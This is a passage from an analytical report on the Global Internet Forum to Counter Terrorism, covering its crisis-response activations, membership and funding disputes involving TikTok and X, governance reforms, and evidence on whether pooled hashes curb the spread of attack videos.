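| Rome, September 2026 | 19 minutes | 23 hours 8 minutes | 42 |
| Umhlali, October 2026 | 30 minutes | 25 hours 30 minutes | 4 |
| Kuching, October 2026 | 29 minutes | 31 hours 8 minutes | 826 |

The length of an activation has little to do with how much members find. The longest of the five, the Banga case, yielded the fewest items. It ran from a Friday afternoon to a Monday afternoon, so the weekend may explain its length better than the video does.

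GIFCT published its public notices faster in 2026. It took half an hour or less in all four cases, compared with 79 minutes after a 2023 shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, which was similar to its time for Buffalo. This fits its statement that the 2025 revision improved public notification. But public notices do not help moderators find a video, so the time from the attack to the activation is a more useful measure. GIFCT's summaries of the 2026 cases give times only from the activation, so they cannot show whether the board now decides faster than it did for Buffalo.

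### Why activations have risen

GIFCT had activated the framework 35 times by the end of 2025, counting the Christchurch prototype, and 14 of those activations came in 2025. It activated the framework another 28 times in 2026 by 10 November, twice the previous annual record. The table groups the entries in GIFCT's public log, *Incident Response Activity*, by whether the activation type was for content from the attacker.

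| Year | Attacker's content | Other types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2022 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Changed criteria explain much of the rise in activations. GIFCT made six activations in the first eight months of 2025 under the old levels. It then made eight in less than four months under the new types, and seven of those involved no content from the attacker. The new types cover attacks that GIFCT might previously have discussed with members without activating anything.

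Older figures also suggest that GIFCT has become readier to activate its framework. In its Buffalo debrief, in June 2022, GIFCT counted more than 270 violent events that had prompted members to communicate since it set up the framework. It had activated the framework for eight of them, or about one in 34. In 2025 it did so for 14 of 113 events, or one in eight. Events rose by perhaps a quarter, from roughly 90 a year to 113, while annual activations rose about fivefold. GIFCT may have changed how it counts events, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

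The increase in the left-hand column is harder to dismiss. GIFCT recorded ten Perpetrator Content Incidents in 2026, compared with at most four incidents of comparable types in any earlier year. The looser definition may account for some of the ten, but it cannot explain why the pace has changed since the revision, because the published definition has stayed the same. GIFCT activated this type only twice between September 2025 and the end of March 2026, then nine times by late October. Six of those nine activations came between 14 September and 21 October, whereas the first six for attackers' content had taken three and a half years.

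More attackers may be filming their attacks, perhaps in imitation of one another. GIFCT may also be finding more of the footage, since TikTok, Snap and the gaming platform Roblox joined in 2025, giving GIFCT contacts at services where young attackers are likely to post. The log does not show how much each contributed. Most likely, changed criteria produced most of the increase in the total, and the increase in filmed attacks is at least partly real.

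### Slow approval and uncertain motives

The board's approval adds a delay in the first hours, when people are saving and editing the video. GIFCT could shorten the delay by letting its staff open the database at once and asking the board to confirm the decision later. But if staff misjudged the footage, members could block news reports or a bystander's evidence on many services before the board reviewed the decision. The right choice depends on how often staff misjudge footage, which GIFCT does not report, and on how long approval takes, which it last published for the Halle attack.

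GIFCT's mission concerns terrorism and violent extremism, but investigators can take weeks to establish an attacker's motive. The old protocol avoided this problem by including "mass violence", which GIFCT's working group explained as a concession to how little anyone knows early on. This allowed GIFCT to respond to a school shooting in Perry, Iowa, without first deciding whether the attacker had a political cause. The drawbacks are a wider remit than the organisation's name suggests and inconsistent labels. GIFCT called the Eskişehir stabbing a violent extremist event in its notice and a mass violent event in its guide to the protocol.

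The public definition of a Perpetrator Content Incident no longer includes mass violence. Under a strict reading, GIFCT would have to determine the attacker's motive before members could pool hashes. Staff can classify an unclear case as an advisory in the meantime, but GIFCT has described hash sharing as a feature of Perpetrator Content Incidents only, so copies of the attacker's content would keep circulating while staff waited for the facts.

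### The war in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, and some of its fighters filmed the killings. GIFCT activated the Incident level, the lowest of its three response levels. GIFCT (2023) announced six days later that it was giving members regular briefings and tailored analysis. It did not move to either higher level, which would have let members add the attackers' footage to the database as part of a crisis response.

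There was a good case that the Content Incident Protocol should have been activated. The attackers had filmed murders for an audience, and the footage was circulating widely, so the protocol's four conditions appeared to be met. Hamas is not on the United Nations list of al-Qaeda and Islamic State entities that the database started from, so formal activation would have been the clearest way for members to pool hashes of its videos.

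The argument against activating the protocol during a war is that it was designed for attacks that end. GIFCT closes an activation when the violence has stopped and uploads have fallen, and in a war neither may happen for months or years. Journalists, investigators and families also have reasons to share footage of a war, so a long activation would increase the risk of removing material that people need. If GIFCT had opened the database to one side's recordings, it would also have had to decide what to do about killings that the other side filmed.

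In its explanation on 1 November, GIFCT described the framework as a tool for scenarios like Christchurch and said that it remained ready to use the higher levels "when content meets the agreed criteria." This implied that no content had met them yet, but GIFCT did not say which condition the Hamas videos failed. The decision may have been sound, but outsiders could not check it against the published rules.

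Under the 2025 revision, a similar war would fit most easily under an Incident Advisory, because that type covers events with no obvious end. GIFCT could then brief members for as long as the fighting lasted. The revision does not settle the 2023 dispute over when an attacker's video from within a war should lead to a Perpetrator Content Incident.

### Governments with protocols of their own

GIFCT's crisis procedure is one of several, and an attack can trigger more than one. Britain has had a national protocol since 2017. Australia, New Zealand, the European Union and the Christchurch Call developed theirs in the second half of 2019. All are voluntary, and the working group found them similar enough to operate together. Governments use theirs mainly to communicate with companies and one another, while GIFCT members use theirs mainly to share information and hashes.

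The protocols start under different conditions, however. The European and Christchurch Call protocols require a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack, so a mass shooting with no known motive could trigger GIFCT's old protocol but not the other two. A company might then receive an emergency alert from GIFCT while its government contacts were still deciding whether there was an emergency. GIFCT tries to limit the confusion by telling those who run the other protocols what it has done. After the Louisville shooting, it alerted representatives of both protocols and the US government, although members found only one version of the video to hash (GIFCT, 2023).

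The European Union has since added legal powers to the voluntary arrangements. Its Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle harmful and illegal content, includes crisis provisions that lawmakers added late in the negotiations. *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, notes that these provisions drew less attention than the rest of the law. The provisions give regulators a formal role during a crisis, so a platform dealing with an attack in Europe may have to answer to a regulator while its moderators are still working through GIFCT's hashes.

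## Deciding who joins, who pays and who governs

GIFCT can share alerts and hashes only with companies that have applied to join and that its Operating Board has accepted, whereas a regulator can compel a platform to answer questions during a crisis. The companies on that board compete with many of the applicants and fund GIFCT's operating budget, so arguments about membership, money and power have tended to involve the same few firms.

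### Six conditions for joining

GIFCT (2026) counted 44 member companies at its annual forum in November, up from 39 at the end of 2025 and four in 2017. The number of independent firms is smaller because some members share an owner. GitHub, one of the seven members that joined in 2025, belongs to Microsoft, and GIFCT's *Membership* page lists Meta, Facebook and Instagram separately. The page also lists Bluesky, Spotify and Linktree, a service people use to collect links to their other accounts.

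An applicant has to meet six criteria, which GIFCT set out in its report for 2025:

- a public policy that explicitly prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity
- a way to receive and act on reports of illegal or rule-breaking activity, and on users' appeals
- a desire to explore new technical ways to counter terrorist activity
- regular public transparency reports that include the number of removals
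- a public commitment to human rights in line with the United Nations' guiding principles for business
- support for civil society groups that challenge terrorism and violent extremism

These criteria concern a company's policies and procedures. None of them limits how much terrorist material a service may carry or how long the company may take to remove it. An applicant can meet the technical criterion just by expressing interest in the shared database. A company can therefore be a member without using the database, and can belong for years without contributing a hash.

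The criteria do change what some companies do, however. In 2025 six platforms that were working with GIFCT's membership staff made a public commitment to human rights, and three published their first transparency report. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021), a study GIFCT commissioned from the non-profit BSR, reported that interviewees saw the criteria as GIFCT's main source of leverage over its members. That leverage is greatest before a company joins, when GIFCT can still refuse it membership.

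Tech Against Terrorism used to prepare applicants for membership, but GIFCT ended that partnership and launched its own Membership Advisory Program in 2025. GIFCT staff tell applicants which criteria they don't yet meet and help them write the necessary policies. A human rights review follows, and then GIFCT, its members and the board confirm the new member. BSR helped with these reviews in 2025, but GIFCT planned to take them over from 2026. Applicants get quicker and more direct help this way. The drawback is that GIFCT, which wants to grow, now decides without an outside partner whether applicants are ready.

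### TikTok's failed application

TikTok had passed the training for applicants when its application reached the board in March 2023. WIRED reported in September 2024 that the application failed because two of the four companies on the board abstained. The board said it was worried about China, where TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based.

This worry had some basis. Members add hashes without one another's approval, so a government with influence over one member could press it to hash videos by dissidents whom that government calls terrorists. Members also exchange information about attackers' accounts during emergencies, and they might share less if they thought a government was reading it.

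The BSR assessment had considered companies in this position two years earlier. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommended assessing each company's ownership and the pressure it faced from its home government case by case, without a list of excluded countries. They preferred to admit risky companies with safeguards, and cautioned against assuming that firms outside the United States were more dangerous than American ones. One safeguard was an associate membership, under which a company could check uploads against the database and take part in crisis responses but could not add hashes.

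Associate membership would have given TikTok's moderators everyone else's hashes while preventing TikTok from adding false entries. It would have done less to prevent information from leaking. In July 2021 GIFCT's executive director had listed membership tiers among changes for the next six to 12 months (Rasmussen (2021), in *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen*). Twenty months later, the board still seems to have treated TikTok's application as a choice between full membership and none.

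The harm from leaving TikTok out is harder to judge. Between the failed vote and the end of 2024, GIFCT opened the database for footage from five attacks, in Louisville, Perry, Levittown, Eskişehir and Volgograd. At the end of 2025 the database held about 3,000 hashes with labels for those attacks. TikTok, one of the world's largest video services, could not use those hashes or the roughly two million others. It may have found many of the same videos itself, and it still had some involvement with GIFCT. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, GIFCT's current executive director, said in a 2026 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that TikTok had been active in many of GIFCT's projects and events while it was a candidate.

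TikTok became a member in 2025. Fink said the company had worked with GIFCT's staff until it met all the criteria, which suggests that it had not met them before. That is hard to reconcile with WIRED's account, in which TikTok had passed its training and the obstacle was China. Both accounts could be true if GIFCT's requirements or TikTok's policies changed in between, but Fink did not say what had changed or mention the abstentions.

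Joining gave TikTok access to alerts, research and contacts at other companies, but it was not among the 23 services that GIFCT listed at the end of 2025 as connected to the database or in the process of connecting. There was no sign yet that TikTok was matching uploads against its rivals' hashes or adding its own, so the board's fear about what a Chinese-owned company might do with the database had hardly been tested.

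The vote also exposed a conflict of interest, because Facebook and YouTube had a say in whether TikTok could join, and both compete directly with it for viewers of short videos. GIFCT tells prospective members that joining improves a company's credibility with policymakers, so keeping a rival out could harm that rival's standing with them. The reporting doesn't show that any board member abstained for this reason. But two companies were able to block an application by abstaining, without explaining themselves publicly, and a rejected rival would have reason to be suspicious.

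### X stops paying and stays

As a founder, Twitter held one of the four board seats. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X, it stopped paying its share of GIFCT's costs, according to WIRED, but Khaleej Times, summarising a 2024 report in The Sunday Times, said X had failed to make its full contribution. WIRED reported that the other founders could have expelled X but did not. X left the board in September 2024 and ended its membership in 2025.

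Besides the complaint about money, members believed that X's seat on the board undermined GIFCT's credibility, according to The Sunday Times, because X had dismissed much of its moderation team and propaganda from banned groups was easy to find there. GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee wrote in its 2023 report that it was "increasingly concerned by significant reductions" in safety work at certain platforms. The committee did not name any company, but The Sunday Times reported that it meant X.

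GIFCT said X left to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts. That explains little, because Meta, Microsoft and YouTube all run far larger internal safety operations than GIFCT does and still belong to it, and a company that wants to find more terrorist material on its own service would normally want its competitors' hashes. X may have decided that the benefit didn't justify the staff time, or it may have disliked the association. GIFCT made dues compulsory in the year X left, although neither GIFCT nor Fink connected the two events.

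The other founders had understandable reasons not to expel X. They could have lost its hashes, its emergency contacts and the warnings about terrorist links that Twitter had begun sending other companies in 2018, while terrorists carried on using its service. Accepting those losses would have made sense only if the founders believed that expulsion would change X's behaviour or deter other companies, and Musk had shown little sign of caring what GIFCT thought.

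GIFCT also lacked a clear rule to enforce. Allison-Hope and colleagues had proposed a process for removing members, with warnings and a chance to improve before expulsion. The board, which included X, would still have made the final decision. The five grounds for removal included persistently adding material that did not qualify for the database and no longer meeting the membership criteria. The grounds did not specifically include failure to pay, although the last one covered anything else that seriously harmed GIFCT's mission. Rasmussen promised to set up an expulsion process within six to 12 months.

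Contributions were voluntary at the time, so X did not break a binding obligation. The case resembles what King and Lenox found in the chemical industry, whose trade association never expelled a company for ignoring its code. In both cases membership brought some prestige, and the organisation did little when a member stopped doing its part. Compulsory dues give GIFCT a clearer rule, but a founder with a permanent seat would still be the hardest member to enforce it against.

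### From founders' gifts to compulsory dues

From 2020 to 2022, GIFCT depended on donations from its founders. Other members could use its services without paying, and WIRED reported complaints about free riders.

Free riding matters more for GIFCT as an organisation than for the database. If a small company uses a hash that Meta added, Meta loses nothing. But helping a new member write its policies or connect its software takes up limited staff time, so each new member that pays nothing adds to the founders' bill. The founders also wanted more members, since terrorists were moving to smaller services, and a high fee would have kept out the firms that most needed help.

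GIFCT introduced mandatory dues in 2025 to create what it called a more sustainable and equitable financial model. That year it received $3,760,921 from members and outside donors and spent $3,239,223, leaving a surplus of about $522,000. The table shows the spending by purpose.

| Purpose | 2025 spending | Share of all expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Member support | $1,226,367 | 37.9% |
| Administration and operations | $879,937 | 27.2% |
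| Academic research network | $391,669 | 12.1% |
| Events and work with outside groups | $347,193 | 10.7% |
| Incident response and hash-sharing database | $215,588 | 6.7% |
| Working groups | $115,642 | 3.6% |
| Fundraising | $62,827 | 1.9% |

The activities GIFCT is best known for therefore took up about 7 per cent of its spending. The figure is 9.4 per cent in GIFCT's own chart, which leaves out administration and fundraising. Some staff time spent on the database may appear under member support, so 7 per cent could be too low. GIFCT spent almost twice as much on its academic network, based at King's College London, as on the database and crisis response together.

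If the 39 members had split GIFCT's expenses equally, each would have paid about $83,000. That is trivial for Microsoft but could be a salary at a small file-sharing site, so equal dues would make it hard to recruit small companies. Dues have not visibly stopped GIFCT from growing, since it had five more members by November 2026. Readers cannot tell from the accounts how much of the cost has shifted away from the founders, because GIFCT publishes only a single total for contributions.

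GIFCT's accounts also leave out most of the cost of cooperation, because members pay their own moderators and engineers. If each of the 23 services on the database list assigned one employee to this work at $150,000 a year, the total would be $3.45 million, more than GIFCT spent in 2025. A company's actual cost could be much lower if its matching system needs little attention, or much higher if it reviews every match by hand. A company deciding whether to join has to consider these costs as well as the dues.

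### Who sits on the board

For GIFCT's first years as an independent body, only the four founding companies sat on its Operating Board. Allison-Hope and colleagues concluded that this was "not a sustainable model" beyond the short term. They recommended that GIFCT consider, after two years, whether to move to a multi-stakeholder board, where people from outside the industry would share in decisions.

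GIFCT rewrote its governance rules in 2024 and widened the board, but only to other companies. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube keep permanent seats, and the other members can elect up to two more companies each year. Members chose the chat service Discord and the livestreaming site Twitch for 2026. GIFCT (2025) presented the election as following BSR's advice, and similar advice from the Independent Advisory Committee, to expand the board beyond the founders. That is partly fair, since BSR had objected to a board of founders alone. But BSR also asked GIFCT to consider giving votes to people who do not work for technology companies, and the 2024 rules did not give them votes.

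The election makes a difference to companies that joined later. Discord and Twitch host live conversation and video, so they face problems that the founders may give less attention. They are not typical of small members, though, because Twitch belongs to Amazon and Discord is itself a large company. The three founders also had a majority of the five seats in 2026. At the November forum, GIFCT announced that it was opening another elected seat. If the founders keep three seats and members fill the rest, the founders will have half the board and will no longer be able to outvote the elected companies.

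### The advisers

Outsiders have had a formal voice since 2020 through the Independent Advisory Committee. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, civil society representatives must be in the majority and the chair cannot come from a government. Any government on the committee must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to protect human rights online. This rule partly addresses the worry that authoritarian governments might use GIFCT to get speech removed, but democratic governments can also ask for too much speech to be removed.

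Some advisers told WIRED that they had no power. In a strict sense they were right, because the committee was designed only to make recommendations, which the board could decline. BSR had suggested requiring the board to reply formally, which would have made the advice harder to ignore. The committee wrote annual reports for 2023 and 2024, and the board published a reply to the first. But after the committee warned in 2023 about falling safety standards at a company on the board, that company kept its seat for most of the following year.

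The committee's chair, Jonathan Russell, complained more politely in GIFCT's report for 2025. He wrote that the advisers unanimously called for "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and its board. Their unanimity suggests that the committee was probably dissatisfied with its influence.

On 18 November 2026 GIFCT announced that a new Independent Advisory Council would replace the committee. It described the new model as more flexible and integrated, and as drawing more on expertise. Closer integration could give advisers a say before the board decides, when advice is most useful. It could also make them less willing to criticise the companies in public. The committee's annual reports were one of the few places where people with inside knowledge of GIFCT could do that, so an early test will be whether the council publishes its own reports.

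### What happened to the 47 recommendations

BSR's assessment contained 47 recommendations. BSR worked on it from December 2020 to May 2021 and consulted about 40 outside people and organisations as well as the member companies. GIFCT paid for the study, but BSR kept editorial control. In his reply, Rasmussen sorted the recommendations into those already under way, those for the next six to 12 months and those that would take longer. The table tracks seven of them.

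| BSR's recommendation | Timetable in July 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish membership criteria based on human rights | Under way | GIFCT published them |
| Adopt a human rights policy | 6–12 months | GIFCT adopted one |
| Recruit more kinds of company, especially outside the US | 6–12 months | Membership grew from over a dozen to 44 and now covers games, audio and file storage |
| Have advisers report annually and the board respond | 6–12 months | Advisers reported for 2023 and 2024, and the board published a reply to the first report |
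| Consider geographic diversity when choosing governments as advisers | 6–12 months | In August 2026 the six governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand |
| Review the case for a multi-stakeholder board | Two years | The board added elected companies but no outsiders |
| Require members to disclose how they use the database | Longer term | The six membership criteria do not include this |

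GIFCT did best on the recommendations it could carry out by writing a policy or recruiting members. It made less progress on those that would have given outsiders a vote or exposed what individual companies do. Limited resources may explain some of this, because a small staff can write a policy more easily than it can persuade dozens of companies to publish new data. But the founders, who had the final say, also had the most to lose from the recommendations that stalled.

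Rasmussen softened at least one recommendation when he accepted it. BSR wanted GIFCT to publish the minutes of board and advisory committee meetings, but he promised only summaries. He also twice listed a plan to develop measures of how members use the database, once for the next six to 12 months and once for the longer term. GIFCT later postponed the plan.

The Combating Terrorism Center asked Fink about criticism that GIFCT keeps its internal deliberations secret. She pointed to its annual transparency report and said GIFCT continued to make progress on many of BSR's recommendations. The annual reports contain a good deal about the database and activations, but less about disagreements between members. In its report for 2025, GIFCT welcomed TikTok and thanked X without mentioning the failed vote or the unpaid contributions.

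### The "content cartels" objection

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made the best-known case against arrangements of this kind in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She used the term "content cartels" for platforms that work together to remove content or people from their services without adequate oversight. In an ordinary cartel, companies that should be competing agree on prices, so customers can't find a better deal elsewhere. Douek was concerned that platforms could similarly agree on what speech to remove, leaving people unable to turn to a competitor.

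If Facebook wrongly removes an activist's video, the activist can try YouTube, and if YouTube allows it, that may show that Facebook made a mistake. Shared decisions weaken that protection, because one company's mistake can spread to the others, and each can say it was only acting on a match. A joint body can also reassure politicians that the problem is under control, even if nobody outside can check.

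GIFCT's defenders usually reply that some coordination is better than none, since small companies would otherwise have to find every copy of a massacre video themselves. They can add that members do not have to remove anything. X's case partly supports them, because a cartel needs a way to make its members comply, and GIFCT could not get X, one of its founders, to pay. But the harm Douek describes can occur without enforcement, because a company with few moderators will often trust a larger one's judgement anyway.

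Douek accepted that platforms sometimes need to cooperate. The reply is much stronger against people who want to abolish the database than against her demand for oversight. An independent auditor could check a sample of hashes without slowing the response to an attack. BSR recommended steps toward oversight, including access for researchers and outside reviews of whether hashes fit the taxonomy. In 2021, Rasmussen listed both among the longer-term commitments. At the end of 2025, outsiders still had no access to the database.

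## Measuring whether pooling reduces the spread

Outsiders cannot search the database, so they have to judge GIFCT by what happens to the videos. They could reasonably start with GIFCT's own goals. In its report for 2025, GIFCT wrote that activating the Incident Response Framework should help platforms learn of an attack's footage sooner, reduce the amount in circulation and improve communication between companies, governments and civil society. The first two are measurable, but the report has no figures for either.

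### What would count as success

The most important result of pooling would be fewer views, because a video can traumatise or recruit only the people who watch it. The audience for the original broadcast is a poor guide to total views. At most 28 people watched the Buffalo gunman's livestream in May 2022, but millions later saw the footage, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), British regulator Ofcom's review of how companies responded.

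Faster removal would also be a success, but the average removal time can be low even when a widely watched copy stays up. Suppose a platform removes 99 copies within a minute and leaves the hundredth up for a day, during which a million people watch it. The platform has failed even though its median removal time is no more than a minute.

A third sign would be fewer re-uploads, but people also stop uploading a video when they lose interest or find a site that doesn't remove it. Anyone counting re-uploads on GIFCT members' platforms therefore also needs to know how much material has moved to services outside the pool.

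GIFCT's published totals do not measure whether pooling reduces the spread of terrorist content. A hash that never matches an upload prevents nothing, and the number of activations depends on how many attacks happen and how readily GIFCT responds to them. The 870 distinct items that members added after the Buffalo attack are also ambiguous. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, a New Public newsletter published the following week, presents the total as a sign that members worked quickly, but the total also means that people had made 870 versions and put them online.

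An old complaint from the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group that favours regulation, was that GIFCT kept announcing how many hashes it had without explaining how much content they had helped to remove. GIFCT still does not publish the number of matches.

### JustPaste.it, a site with one employee

The best evidence that a small company can use the pool comes from GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism's case study of the text-sharing site JustPaste.it. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* describes the study in some detail.

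JustPaste.it had one employee. Facebook gave it a developer's help, a handbook and support at every stage of the technical work, and the site was ready to remove matched content after about a month. According to the case study, the database let the site consult material others had already verified and rely less on user reports and government requests.

A month of work is a lot for a company that size, but otherwise one person would have had to find and judge terrorist videos in many languages. The study therefore supports the claim that sharing makes an otherwise impossible job manageable. It is weaker evidence that less propaganda reached readers, because the reported results cover setting up the system and don't include counts of matches, removals or views. JustPaste.it also had unusual help from Facebook, which lent it a developer. The pool would grow slowly if every small member needed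 the same help.

The Counter Extremism Project argued instead that if a one-person site could connect in a month, small companies could cope with a law requiring them to remove known terrorist content. It also pointed out that members don't have to act on a match, so the number of connected companies is also an unreliable measure.

### Two official inquiries into the Buffalo video

The Buffalo attack tested the pool under much harder conditions. Ofcom and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, each published a report on the attack in October 2022. Ofcom held more than 20 meetings with companies, researchers and governments but did not use its formal powers, so its report relies on what they chose to share. James's office worked from thousands of pages of documents that it had subpoenaed from social media companies, BuzzFeed News reported.

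Both inquiries describe a video that spread from one service to others. Twitch cut the stream quickly, but James concluded that a viewer had recorded it and that the recording then spread widely on fringe sites, according to Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*. Ofcom thought this likely but unproven. Facebook told Ofcom that people on its services had mostly shared links to the footage on other sites and seldom posted the footage itself.

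One of those sites was Streamable, a video host outside GIFCT. New Public judged that it played a significant part in keeping the footage available. Streamable had no access to the hashes that would have identified the file, and GIFCT's members could not yet share hashes of links to it. Ofcom found that arrangements like this kept copies and edited versions accessible for longer. By 19 May, five days after the attack, Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts companies whether or not they are members, had identified 105 unique copies of the footage and manifesto on 26 platforms.

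The attorney general's numbers are harder to interpret. BuzzFeed News reported that Meta had automatically removed about a million items, and that investigators found the video 17 times on Reddit, seven times on Instagram and twice on Twitter. Facebook had counted 1.5 million videos on the first day after Christchurch, but the two totals may cover different kinds of material or different lengths of time. Meta also did not say how many of the million items it caught with a competitor's hash.

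Ofcom tried to isolate the effect of the companies' response by comparing the Buffalo attack with the Memphis shootings of September 2022, which the gunman partly streamed on Facebook. GIFCT activated the Content Incident Protocol both times, but the Buffalo footage spread much further. Ofcom concluded that industry responses "appear to have played very little role in determining spread", and that a small, dedicated group of supporters can make a great difference. The Buffalo attacker had such supporters, whereas the Memphis shootings did not seem to be ideological.

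GIFCT's database fits that account. At the end of 2025 it held 46,280 hashes labelled Buffalo and 3,703 labelled Memphis. But Ofcom's conclusion goes further than its comparison allows. The comparison shows that supporters matter, but it can't rule out an effect from the protocol, because GIFCT responded to both attacks. Without the protocol, both videos might have spread further.

Ofcom was more favourable elsewhere in the same review, reporting that some experts it interviewed believed the database and the protocol had significantly reduced the volume and spread of terrorist images and videos on members' platforms since Christchurch. Ofcom did not name these experts or give figures for the reduction. It lists GIFCT, Google and Twitch among those it consulted, along with independent researchers, so some of this may be the companies' view of their own work.

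### Searching for the videos years later

Researchers can look for copies of the video without the companies' records. The Counter Extremism Project's *Content Moderation Shortcomings Are Topic Of Tech-Led Counterterrorism Initiative* reports that the group's staff could still easily find the video on Google Drive and the Internet Archive a year after the Christchurch attack. That proves some copies survived, but a handful of successful searches cannot show whether many did.

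Squire made a far more systematic search on behalf of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights group, and described it in *Digital Threat Report*. She used software from Pex, a company that helps musicians and film-makers find unauthorised copies of their work. The software searches more than 20 platforms and can recognise a clip as short as one second. She gave it one copy of the Christchurch video, two of the Halle video and one of the Buffalo video. The Christchurch attacker had played music during the shooting, so Squire had to discard over 50,000 matches with unrelated videos that used the same songs.

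She found at least 15,000 copies and adaptations from the three attacks over five years. Of these, 12,246 were Christchurch videos that people posted on the day of the attack, including 5,251 on Twitter. If the total is close to 15,000, fewer than 3,000 were left for Halle, Buffalo and all later copies of Christchurch. Successful cooperation after Christchurch could explain this, but so could less attention to the later attacks, and her search can't show which.

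The search also missed many copies. Facebook alone reported that about 300,000 got past its upload filter on the first day after Christchurch, roughly 24 times as many as Squire found on all the platforms together. Pex does not cover Telegram, Kiwifarms or sites that specialise in gore, so Squire could not measure how much material had moved to them.

The measured spread also depends on how people search. In Squire's data, Twitter had 61 per cent of the Buffalo videos posted in the first five days, but the attorney general's investigators found the video there only twice. They may have searched at a different time, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any claim about a platform's success that relies on one kind of search.

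Squire's results on surviving copies are more reliable, because a single copy proves that a platform missed it or chose to keep it. Five years after Christchurch, she found dozens of copies of the three attackers' videos on services including X, Facebook, Vimeo, Reddit, Dailymotion and Streamable. Some people had set the sounds of the attacks to music or made the footage look like a video game, and hashes could easily miss these edited versions. But many of the copies on X were unedited. The database holds tens of thousands of hashes for Christchurch, so a lack of hashes cannot explain why the unedited copies were still there.

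Vimeo removed six copies within a day of Squire reporting them. Some months later she found ten more on the site, and Vimeo removed those within a few days. Its moderators evidently agreed that the videos should come down, so the problem was detecting them.

At X, the problem was the moderation decision. Squire reported 13 videos, and 17 days later X replied that none had broken its rules. It removed 12 of them only after her organisation asked for comment. X was still a GIFCT member at the time. A better hash might have brought the videos to a moderator sooner, but it would not have changed the decision.

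### What companies told the Australian regulator

Searches show what got through but not why. In March 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to ask six companies how they dealt with terrorist material between April 2023 and February 2024. eSafety's *Summary of industry responses to mandatory transparency notices* (2025) shows that "uses hash matching" can describe very different systems. The report has no answers from X, which challenged the demand in a tribunal.

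| Service | Checks for known terrorist videos | Gaps during the period |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Exact-match hashes | No perceptual hashes |
| Google Drive | Files that users shared | Files that users only stored |
| Facebook and Instagram | Posts and unencrypted messages | End-to-end encrypted messages |
| WhatsApp | Videos in user reports | Channels and Status posts |
| Reddit | Public and private communities | No outside source of hashes reported |
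| Telegram | Groups and channels | Ordinary one-to-one chats |

YouTube's entry is the most surprising, because YouTube helped found the pool and took hashes from it. GIFCT stores both cryptographic and perceptual hashes. A member that uses only the cryptographic ones can be fully connected to the database and still miss a copy with a caption added.

Google later told the regulator that this was incomplete. According to eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025), published in July, Google said that YouTube also used machine-learning classifiers to catch altered copies and new material, and that Drive had a tool for partial matches in shared videos. The regulator had not asked about classifiers, and it accepted that its criticism of exact matching now applied only to YouTube. YouTube may therefore catch edited copies quite well, but those its classifiers catch are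 found by its own software rather than through a competitor's hash.

WhatsApp launched Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences, in June 2023 without checking it for known terrorist material, even though its owner, Meta, had been sharing hashes of such material since 2016. WhatsApp added the checks by May 2024, almost a year later. Similarly, Google already had GIFCT's hashes for YouTube and Drive, but it checked the pictures that users uploaded to Gemini, its AI service, against hashes of child abuse images and not against those of terrorist content.

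Telegram matched uploads only against material it had already removed, and took no hashes from GIFCT. Telegram later said it also routinely reviewed databases from Europol, the EU's police agency. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), a summary of the findings, warns that Telegram could miss videos that other companies had identified long before. This is the regulator's clearest argument for pooling, but eSafety did not test how many videos Telegram missed.

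The companies also reported how long they typically took to deal with a user's report of terrorist material. The median was 4.2 hours for Facebook's main feed, 15.5 for Instagram's, 31.3 for Reddit's public communities and 59.5 for Threads, another Meta service. Telegram took 15 hours for groups and channels. Telegram's faster time than Threads is weak evidence that membership makes little difference, because the companies measured different things. WhatsApp's figure of about 24 hours for direct messages was based on four reports and an assumed maximum waiting time, and YouTube's came from a 2022 study of all kinds of violations. Moderators also handle user reports about new material, for which no hash exists.

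In the same summary, eSafety noted that five years after the attack, Christchurch footage was still among the terrorist material Australians reported most often. Ordinary users still come across the video despite pooling, even in Australia, where the law has exposed companies to large fines since April 2019.

### X after it left

X is the only founder to have left GIFCT, so its departure offers a rough test of what pooling does. *Musk's X is giving terrorism a free pass* (2026), by the British campaign group Good Law Project, describes two tests of how X handled reports in the months after it left. In December 2025 the group reported 120 posts and accounts belonging to banned terrorist organisations and known terrorists, and X took down eight, or 7 per cent. In February 2026 the group and Hope not Hate, an anti-extremism group, reported 35 posts encouraging extreme violence, and X acted on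 four.

Over both rounds X acted on 12 of 155 reports, or just under 8 per cent. This is a poor rate, but it does not measure how much of all the terrorist material on its service X removes, because the campaigners chose what to report and items that X had already caught could not be in the sample. They do not explain in their article how they searched, how long they gave X to respond or whether a second person checked that each item broke the law. They were also campaigning for Ofcom to investigate X, so they had an interest in a striking result.

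X's departure from GIFCT doesn't explain the result either, because the problem was visible more than two years before X left. Squire describes how Twitter laid off thousands of people, including trust and safety staff, in November 2022 and disbanded its outside safety council that December. In the month of the layoffs, The Guardian reported that Twitter had removed copies of the Christchurch video only after New Zealand's government prompted it to. X also refused to act on Squire's 13 reports while it was still a member.

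The test also measured how X responds to user reports, which the database barely affects, because a report sends an item to X's moderators whether or not a hash matches it. Some of the 120 items were accounts, which GIFCT's members do not hash. Measuring what X lost by leaving would require knowing how many uploads it used to catch with other companies' hashes and whether anything has replaced those hashes. X has not published either piece of information.

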